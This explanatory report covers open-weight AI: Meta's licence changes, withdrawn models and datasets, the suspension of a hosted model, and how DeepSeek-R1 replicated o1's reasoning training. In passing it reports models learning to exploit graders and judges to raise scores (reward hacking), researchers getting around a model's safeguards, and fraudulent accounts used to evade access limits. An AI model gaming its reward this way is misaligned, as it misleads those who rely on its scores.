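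In *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay published with the August release, Zuckerberg argued that leaving the most powerful AI to a few institutions would be dangerous and that safety rests on a balance of power. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him as more worried about centralisation than about any specific risk that others discuss. He also wanted American open models to be the best in the world, because Chinese ones were catching up. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta also had a more ordinary motive, since its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and openness would set the company apart and win it some political support.

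The explanation changed once Meta had a model near the frontier. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, reports Wang as saying that Meta would generally keep its strongest models closed because of "both safety and capabilities". Five weeks earlier, Zuckerberg had told an interviewer that it was quite dangerous for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The two positions are hard to reconcile. Wang's reason is also ambiguous, since "capabilities" could refer to how people might misuse a model or to what it is worth to Meta. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the closed model as a product for subscribers and paying developers, which fits the commercial reading at least as well as the one about misuse.

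Meta's open models now lag behind its best ones. In August, Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. It still intended to in September, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), but by then it had launched version 1.3. Muse Spark Open came out in October, three days after Muse Wonder. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks it is most likely version 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, Meta released the weights a little over nine weeks after promising them, and by then it had launched two better models.

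### What the new licence allows

Muse Spark Open also came with more conditions than Glimmer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions only "limited commercial terms". Lambert went through the licence and found four restrictions:

- Products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse".
- A company that deploys the model and takes in more than $20 million a month, across its whole business, needs a separate agreement with Meta.
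- Users must accept a policy on acceptable uses.
- The terms extend to derivatives and to the model's output, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely use that output to train another model.

The terms allow research and applications inside a company. Lambert expects many users to ignore the restrictions, as nearly everyone ignored similar branding rules before, and expects Meta to pursue only flagrant cases. No court has tested the terms. They will probably bind large companies with lawyers and do little to restrain anyone else, much like LLaMA's research licence in 2023.

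The revenue rule matters more than it would have in 2023, because few people can run this model at home. It uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token, which makes it fairly quick, but the computer has to hold all of them in memory. Meta's example desktop setup is a pair of Apple's Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, more than a hundred times what the smallest LLaMA needed under llama.cpp. Most users will instead rent the model from hosting companies, seven of which Meta named at launch. These companies are also the businesses most likely to need Meta's permission once they grow.

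European law may have given Meta another reason to divide its models this way. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act exempts free and open models from some documentation duties, unless they pose "systemic risk". But Muse Spark Open has a revenue limit and an acceptable use policy, so it may not count as free and open, and may gain little from the exemption.

### The move to Chinese base models

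By the time Meta closed its best models, much of the community had already left Llama. The *State of AI Report 2025*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, tracked the new derivatives uploaded to Hugging Face each month. Llama's share fell from about half in late 2024 to about 15% in 2025, while the share of Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose to more than 40%.

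Downloads moved in the same direction, though less sharply. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers' models accounted for about 17% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American developers' 16%. Much of the rest went to models uploaded by volunteers and small groups, many of them adapted from the big companies' releases.

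Neither measure is a good guide to how much people use a model. Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, small models get far more downloads than large ones, and many derivatives are compressed copies or abandoned experiments. A company that installs a model once and serves it to a million customers adds almost nothing to either count. Still, both measures show a change of supplier, and the new supplier's users include large companies. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service system.

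Developers' move away from Llama is hard to blame on Meta's closing, because Llama was still open in 2025. But its new models were disappointing and infrequent, while Alibaba released Qwen in many sizes and updated it often. DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (which makes GLM) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) were also releasing strong models. Developers could switch easily, for the reasons already described, and they moved to whichever open-weight models were best. Most of them weren't waiting for Muse Spark when Meta withheld it in April 2026.

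By October 2026, very few of the best open models were American. Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one, not counting Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection, which both came out that week. Those two roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open above GLM 5.2 and close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but behind Kimi K3, which was already three months old, and GLM 5.3, which was two months old.

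This comparison relies largely on one composite benchmark index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Lambert also has a stake in the subject, having worked on American open models and campaigned for more of them. That would, if anything, bias him towards Meta's release, but he still ranked it behind the leading Chinese models.

Lambert also observed that Western open models get far more use than Chinese models of the same size and ability, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first. Some of the developers who moved to Qwen or Kimi would therefore probably come back for a comparable American model. Developers in China could adopt American models too. Wang expects them to use Meta's, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

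### Whether the community can supply itself

The Llama community kept going after Llama lost its lead because other companies kept releasing weights. This is good evidence that no single supplier was essential, but it doesn't show that the community could do without suppliers altogether. Perhaps half a dozen companies release open models that come anywhere near the frontier, and each may close its best models for the same reasons Meta did.

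Some suppliers have already become less open. Alibaba never released the weights of Qwen2.5-Max or Qwen3-Max, the largest models it launched in January and September 2025. Lambert notes that other prominent suppliers now limit commercial use by revenue, as Meta does, to take a share of what hosting companies earn. Draft export controls in China could add a legal barrier to open releases.

*Project Greenhouse*, by a team at the University of Waterloo, starts from this risk. To avoid the "dead end" that users of other people's weights may reach, it proposes models that outsiders can rebuild from start to finish. The team treats training as a chain of steps, each turning inputs into an output, and calls a model fully open only if every input and every step behind it is public. To show that this is practical, the team built Gaggle, a family of models that rank search results by relevance. It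 trained them from scratch on public text and then on public relevance judgements, using no more than a handful of chips for most of the work. Gaggle performed competitively with similar tools that other researchers had built on open-weight models.

Sorting search results is a narrow job, though, as the team acknowledges. It considers it unrealistic to compete with industrial laboratories in general reasoning or coding. It expects its own early search systems to be hybrids, perhaps with a proprietary frontier model directing the work and passing individual searches to open models. The dead end therefore looks avoidable for this sort of specialised component, but the warning still applies to general assistants.

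Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, is the best test of whether a public effort can build a general model. Ai2 publishes the training data, the code and intermediate versions along with the weights. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, had up to 32 billion weights. Training the main reasoning version took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, which Ai2 priced at $2.75 million.

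That is about 1.4 million chip-hours, or two-thirds of what OpenAI used for the larger gpt-oss model. Meta reports that Llama 3.1, its largest open model of 2024, took 30.8 million hours on the same type of chip, about 22 times as much. Olmo 3 performed well for its training budget, coming close to a Qwen model of the same size that Alibaba had trained on about six times as much text. But that Qwen model was well short of the best open-weight models of late 2025, let alone the best closed ones.

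Olmo also depends on well-funded organisations for money. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2, and in August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia pledged it $152 million for open models. Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion weights from two Swiss universities, relied on a national supercomputer. These sponsors may have steadier motives than a company that sells AI, and Nvidia gains directly when more people can run models, but there are few of them.

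The other dependence is on the open-weight companies themselves. In its later training, Olmo 3 learned partly from comparisons between the answers of a stronger and a weaker Qwen model. The Waterloo team avoided outside teachers for Gaggle but admits that it often struggles with whether to allow them. It suspects that the important difference is between help that comes once, as a fixed dataset anyone can keep, and help that requires continued access to someone else's model. By that standard Olmo is fairly safe, since Ai2 can keep both the dataset and the Qwen weights. If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, Ai2 would lose the chance to use a better Qwen teacher for the next version.

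If every large supplier stopped releasing open models at once, developers would still have the existing weights and the tools to run and retrain them. For a while, this would probably serve them better than starting again, because a new model trained on Ai2's budget would be weaker than the best one they already had. As those weights aged and further training yielded less, fully open projects would become more valuable because they have the data pipelines and the people who know how to do a full training run, which most users of Llama or Qwen never needed. The quality of the next public model would then depend largely on what a government, a foundation or a chipmaker was willing to pay for.

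## Models and datasets withdrawn after release

Meta left its older Llama weights online when it closed its best models, but other developers have tried to take back models and datasets they had released. In April 2024 Microsoft withdrew a language model, WizardLM-2, within hours of publishing it. In August 2024 the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had been public for 22 months. The dataset behind it, LAION-5B, had been public for almost 21 months when its makers took it down in December 2023. In all three cases, people who already had copies kept them. By contrast, in June 2026 Anthropic switched off a hosted model, Claude Fable 5, for every customer in about three and a half hours.

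### Three withdrawals

Microsoft researchers in China made WizardLM-2 by further training an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. In an apology on 16 April, quoted by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. Microsoft required an internal Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The company therefore withdrew the model to correct a lapse in procedure, and had not announced any particular danger in it.

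Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours after releasing it, because the model had not been tested for toxicity. By then, several people had downloaded it, and they reposted it on both sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had also already put it online. The company kept offering the model, labelled as experimental. It ran the missing test itself and published the results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

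LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. The German non-profit LAION published it in March 2022 for training image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory announced that the dataset included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse (*Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) puts the total at more than 3,000 suspected cases, a third of which outside organisations had confirmed.

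LAION took the dataset down immediately, then worked with Stanford and anti-abuse organisations in Canada and Britain to clean the list. It reissued the dataset after eight months with more than 2,000 links deleted, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source*.

Runway had trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on LAION's data, and another company, Stability AI, had paid for the computing power. According to the Stanford investigation, it was the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. David Thiel, who led the investigation, wanted the model removed from nearly all of the internet and told Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download". Runway left it up for another eight months. People and programs downloaded it from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the final month, according to IEEE Spectrum's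 *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was maintaining. But days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still available. The timing suggests that outside pressure contributed to the removal, although Runway did not say so.

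Stable Diffusion v1.5 remained available on mainstream sites after Runway removed it from Hugging Face. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, kept the model and hundreds of its derivatives, and told IEEE Spectrum that it would act only on evidence of misuse. Users also uploaded the same files to Hugging Face again under other account names. One such copy, posted by flishh with the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, carries a notice that it mirrors the deprecated original and has no connection with Runway. It was still there in August 2026, two years after the removal.

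### What the owners still achieved

When Runway deleted its Stable Diffusion 1.5 page, the most immediate effect was that many programs stopped working, because they fetched the model automatically from that address. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, a user posting as muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned others that the old address no longer worked and that they should use a different one. For most users, this meant changing a line of code. Newcomers were slightly worse off, because they had to choose an unofficial copy and trust whoever had uploaded it.

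Even a small obstacle can stop people who aren't very determined, but the removal hardly created one, since a mirror is available on the same site under nearly the same name. We would need data on abuse images from before and after August 2024 to tell whether the removal prevented any.

Runway had also given up most of its legal control when it released the model. Anyone who took a copy received a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence, as a participant in a discussion on the model's page pointed out in October 2022, just after Stability AI had asked Hugging Face to remove the model as a leak of its intellectual property. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c flagged the page as disputed, then closed the matter when Stability withdrew its request. Meta had stronger legal grounds for its takedown requests over the first LLaMA, because its licence had never allowed the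 public to redistribute the weights.

WizardLM-2 was also released under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that cannot be revoked. Microsoft could perhaps have argued that its researchers had no authority to grant the licence before the safety board approved the model, but no court has had to decide this.

The legal question with LAION-5B was about its content. People who kept the old list held links to illegal images, and after December 2023 they could no longer plausibly say they didn't know. Researchers who wanted to obey the law could switch to the cleaned version. The dataset was also easier to disable than a model because it consists of links. If a website deletes an image, the link to it stops working in every copy of the list. This doesn't affect images that people have already downloaded, but developers have no comparable way to disable model weights on someone else's computer.

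Withdrawing the list mainly helped future training, because developers could train new models on the cleaned version. It did not change models already trained on the old one. Thiel welcomed LAION's work and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Stability AI says it trained later versions of its models on filtered data.

Microsoft's withdrawal also stopped the release of a third version, with 70 billion weights, which the WizardLM team had announced for the following days. Microsoft never released it, so outsiders could restore only the two versions that had already been online.

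Stable Diffusion 1.5 matters less to ordinary users as better models appear. ZXC172, a user who uploaded another copy, describes it in *Stable Diffusion v1.5* as several major generations behind. But people who want to make abusive images prefer it because its makers filtered it only lightly. Newer models don't replace it for that purpose if they have stronger safeguards, so the general tendency of weights to lose value over time gives little protection here.

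### Why copies outlast the original

Sites like Hugging Face store each upload separately under the uploader's account. If the first uploader deletes a model, the copies on other accounts and on people's own computers remain. Sites can recognise exact duplicates by comparing short fingerprints computed from the files, but compressing a model changes nearly all of its stored numbers, so its fingerprint no longer matches the original's.

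In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) reports that between January 2024 and March 2026 it found 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose built-in safeguards had been removed. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies of them, an average of 2.4 per model. Some of the copies are also available through other registries, so no single company can delete them all.

The copies are spread unevenly across models. One producer's 192 models account for roughly 1,800 of the copies, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9, and some altered models may have no copies at all. The totals are approximate because the company counted pages on the site and used a language model to classify them. Even so, other people will usually have several copies of a popular model by the time its producer or a hosting site decides to remove it.

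Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, and at least a thousand others made the rest. A hosting site that wanted to reduce the supply could therefore start with a few accounts. One of the three, which made 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models.

This gives hosting sites influence over what is easy to find, but removing half the copies would not remove half the models. Other accounts may hold the same models, and the owner of a banned account can open a new one. Altered models are also only a small part of what one of the three accounts publishes, so banning it would remove thousands of unrelated models.

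A site's decision to remove something can prompt more copying. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban models made to imitate real people, and gave uploaders a short time before deletion. Users organised an effort to archive the models. Within months, more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Advance notice is fair to legitimate users, but it also gives everyone else time to make copies. Withholding notice doesn't always prevent copying either, since Microsoft gave none and still acted too late.

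### How Claude Fable 5 was switched off and returned

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a hosted model, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of security organisations. Three days later, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the letter as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

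In the passage quoted by News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country or making it available to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The letter did not explicitly order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no such licence and no reliable way to check each user's nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

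Access ended that evening. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves Anthropic's notice to customers and lists its time as 12:50 am Universal Time on 13 June. That was 8:50 pm in Washington, about three and a half hours after the letter arrived. About half an hour later, Amazon's cloud service, which also sold access to the models, posted a notice that it was revoking access in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

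The government was concerned about a report in which Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to customers on 1 July.

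Fable 5 had been available for longer than WizardLM-2, and to far more people, but no customer could put it back online because customers had only its answers. They could in principle have used those answers for distillation, but three days was little time to collect enough. Anthropic could also bring back an altered version for everyone at once. If Microsoft had fixed a fault in WizardLM-2, people with the original weights could have kept using them.

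A government may be tempted to switch off a hosted model on thin evidence because the model is so easy to switch off and on again. Anthropic argued that a narrow way around the safeguards was no reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company had an interest in minimising the problem, but others could not easily judge how serious it was because the government did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security noted at the time. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear which changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreigners.

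### What a legal power of recall can reach

The legal basis was also open to question. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep exports away from foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department's reasoning was new in treating a model itself as a controlled item and in counting access over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite view on remote access to software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. The controls ended less than three weeks after they began.

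If such a power survives in court, it works only where someone still controls access. American export rules generally do not apply to software and technology that is already published, so a similar letter to the developer of an open-weight model would restrict little. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether open-weight models with the same capability remained in unrestricted use. Anthropic's own tests indicate that they did, at least for the flaws in the Amazon report. The models that found those flaws included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI's open-weight family, which remained available as a substitute for that task after the order removed Fable 5.

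Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has explicitly allowed the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For AI systems, which include the products built on such models, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as getting the system back from the organisations using it or disabling it there.

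The provider of a hosted model can both withdraw and recall it by revoking access, as Anthropic did. The developer of an open-weight model can comply with a withdrawal order by taking down its own page, as Runway and Microsoft did without being ordered to. A recall is much harder. A carmaker can trace most owners through registration records and write to them, but the developer of a downloadable model has no list of the people who have copies, especially those who got them from a mirror. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that nobody can roll back every copy, and a legal duty to recall a model doesn't change that.

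Authorities can still act against some of those who host or use a withdrawn model. National regulators can order a company to stop using a dangerous AI system in its business, and a company with customers and assets in Europe will probably obey. Regulators can also pressure hosting sites, although it is less clear that a site breaks the law by keeping a third party's copy of a model that its provider has withdrawn. They have little power over someone running the model privately at home, because the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use.

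A law against possession would avoid this difficulty because it applies to whoever has the copy, though police would still have to find it. The British government introduced a bill of this kind in February 2025, making it an offence to possess an AI model made or adapted for generating images of child sexual abuse. Under the bill, the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 would probably be lawful to keep, because Runway built it as a general image generator, but a derivative trained to generate such images would not.

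## How DeepSeek-R1 reproduced what OpenAI withheld about o1

A withdrawn model survives because other people have copies of it, but outsiders have to work out an unpublished training method for themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept most of the training method secret. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights and explained in a paper how it had trained the model.

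### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), described the general method. Before answering, o1 writes a chain of thought, a long text in which it can try steps, notice errors and start again. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the developer adjusts its weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Two graphs showed that accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more compute for this training and as the model spent longer on each question.

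On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74%. When o1 answered each problem 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer, the score rose to 83%.

OpenAI did not say how it rewarded o1, which algorithm or data it used, or how much compute the training took. It also hid the chain of thought from users, who saw only a summary written by the model. OpenAI said it might want to monitor the raw text for signs of manipulation, which would work only if it did not train the model to make that text presentable. It also cited "competitive advantage" as a reason. A rival that could read o1's reasoning could have trained its own model on it.

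The secrecy was incomplete. The announcement included several full chains of thought from the preview version, so readers could see that o1 produced one continuous text, with hesitations and changes of direction. Three researchers who had worked on o1 described the same behaviour in general terms in a talk that October, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024).

### Why a demonstration helps imitators

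The basic idea behind o1 was already public. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as a specialised extension of telling a model to "think step by step", a trick people had been using since a May 2022 paper. OpenAI showed outsiders that training a model to do this on a large scale worked.

Such proof can change a rival's plans. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it worked. A laboratory that gives it a 10% chance of success expects a $5 million return and should turn it down. If a competitor's success raises that chance to 60%, the expected return becomes $30 million, even though nobody has told the laboratory how to do it. A demonstration also gives a team a score to aim for and a reason to keep going when its first attempts fail. Publicity about GPT-3 had helped its imitators similarly.

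OpenAI's announcement still left a lot to discover. DeepSeek tried and abandoned two approaches that were more elaborate but still fit what OpenAI had disclosed. One used a second model to grade each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or to tell whether one was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. The other was tree search, which explores many possible continuations, as a chess program explores moves. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search.

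It is hard to say how much time OpenAI's announcement saved DeepSeek, which was already using reinforcement learning for mathematics. In February 2024, seven months before the announcement, DeepSeek published the algorithm it later used for R1.

### How the training worked

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with a simple experiment that produced a model called R1-Zero. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had already pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This base model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

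DeepSeek then gave the model questions whose answers a program could check. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, these included about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. In mathematics, the model earned 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. For programming, the checker ran the code against tests. A secondary rule rewarded the model for clearly marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them.

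The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the model's answers to the same question with each other. For each question the model writes a group of G answers, and the checker gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose the model writes four answers and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the model more likely to write the first and fourth answers and less likely to write the other two.

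A correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare. If only one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.9, and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. But if all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves such problems occasionally.

The training procedure adjusts the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over the group and over many questions:

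min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability the updated model gives to answer i, divided by the probability given by the model that wrote the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Taking the smaller of the two terms removes the incentive to push one answer's probability too far in a single update. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. DeepSeek replaced the earlier copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the run.

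GRPO is a variant of an older public algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), that needs less compute. PPO usually trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly matched it after careful tuning. A rival that didn't know about GRPO could probably have achieved similar results with PPO by using more compute.

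DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. Its answers also grew longer, and late in training it wrote "wait" and rechecked its work much more often. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the model's own development, but they also doubled the maximum answer length after step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

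### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at puzzles but unpleasant to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek made R1 from the same base model in four stages:

1. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and an earlier model rewrite them in a more natural style, and trained the base model on the results.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
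3. It had the resulting model write many new solutions and kept the correct ones. It combined about 600,000 of these with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained the base model on the whole set.
4. It ran a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. For general requests, other models judged whether the answers were helpful and harmless.

DeepSeek used the judges' scores for helpfulness only in the last 400 steps because longer training on them taught the model to raise its scores without getting better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* argues that such judges became usable only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

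R1-Zero had already reproduced most of the reasoning ability that OpenAI demonstrated, and the later training stages turned it into a product. They added little to its mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about two points above R1-Zero, and 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics competition, down from R1-Zero's 88.1%. But its score on a test of following exact instructions was 83.3%, up from 46.6%.

### How R1 compared with o1, and what it cost

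The *Nature* supplement compares R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024:

| Test | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 75.7% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2061 | 1444 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 48.9% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
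| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.3% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, but was somewhat behind in science and code editing and far behind in factual knowledge. That pattern is consistent with DeepSeek having recovered the reasoning method but applied it to a base model with weaker factual knowledge.

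DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble using the model from mainland China, so the testing conditions may have differed. It removed test questions from the training data by looking for matching strings of words, but it admits that paraphrased questions could have remained. The 2025 AIME is a better test of R1 because students took it after R1's release. R1 scored 75% on that exam, and o1 scored 80%.

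R1's reasoning training was cheap. According to the supplement, it took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s, which cost $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Of that, $202,000 was for training R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training data, and $82,000 for training R1. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about eight days to train R1-Zero and for a little over three days to train R1.

These figures leave out most of what a newcomer would have to pay for. The base model cost about $6 million, roughly 20 times as much as the reasoning training, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Even that covers only the final training run, not salaries, failed experiments or the tests DeepSeek ran on smaller models. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, cite experts who put the true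 compute costs closer to half a billion dollars. Still, for a company that already had a strong base model and a capable team, the step OpenAI kept secret cost very little.

### Where the ingredients came from

Much of what DeepSeek used was already public. Chain-of-thought prompting and PPO came from published papers. DeepSeek used vLLM, the serving software from Berkeley, to generate answers during training. It also ran early experiments on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models.

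DeepSeek's staff added several important parts themselves. Guo and colleagues credit Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo showed that rewarding only the final result was enough to produce long chains of thought. Zhibin Gou suggested a much looser limit on each update. DeepSeek set this limit, ε, to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, so it took effect only when an answer had become 11 times as likely. With a tighter limit, many tokens contributed nothing to training.

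The project used the H800, a chip that the American company Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. The US government banned its sale there in 2023. Export controls did not stop the project, partly because the reasoning stage needed only 512 chips. The controls may have mattered more for the base model, which took far more computing.

Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of the researchers behind DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 authors with usable records, 111 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just a year. A group of 31 people contributed to all five papers. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors, with similar results. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had careers entirely in China. The group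 that had worked on every paper still numbered 31.

These career histories make it unlikely that DeepSeek depended on people who had learned OpenAI's method by working there. Researchers would not have learned it during a year at an American university. Keeping the team together probably helped more, because it preserved tacit knowledge.

The data are rough, however. Zegart and Johnston matched names against a public catalogue of research papers. They place some current DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and at the drug company Otsuka, which suggests that the catalogue confused people with the same name. They also argue that DeepSeek's researchers were better established than o1's, but the median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, against 338 for OpenAI. Only DeepSeek's core group of 31 did better, and comparing a selected core with OpenAI's whole team is unfair.

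### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models

OpenAI's staff suspected a shortcut. Media reports in January 2025 said they believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek told the referees who reviewed its paper for *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reports. It did acknowledge that the base model had been trained on text written by other AI systems, because that text was all over the web. According to the paper's supplement, some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include them intentionally.

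The dates support part of DeepSeek's account. DeepSeek says its base model's data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, so any OpenAI text in that data should have come from older models. OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought, which probably made the easiest form of copying impossible, because customers could collect o1's answers and summaries but not the reasoning itself.

DeepSeek also ran a more direct test by applying its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1's outputs existed. The trained model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own assistant version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. This is far below o1's score, but it shows that the method can produce a real improvement without any of o1's text.

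The accusations became more serious in February 2026, when OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested outputs, according to Just Security. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

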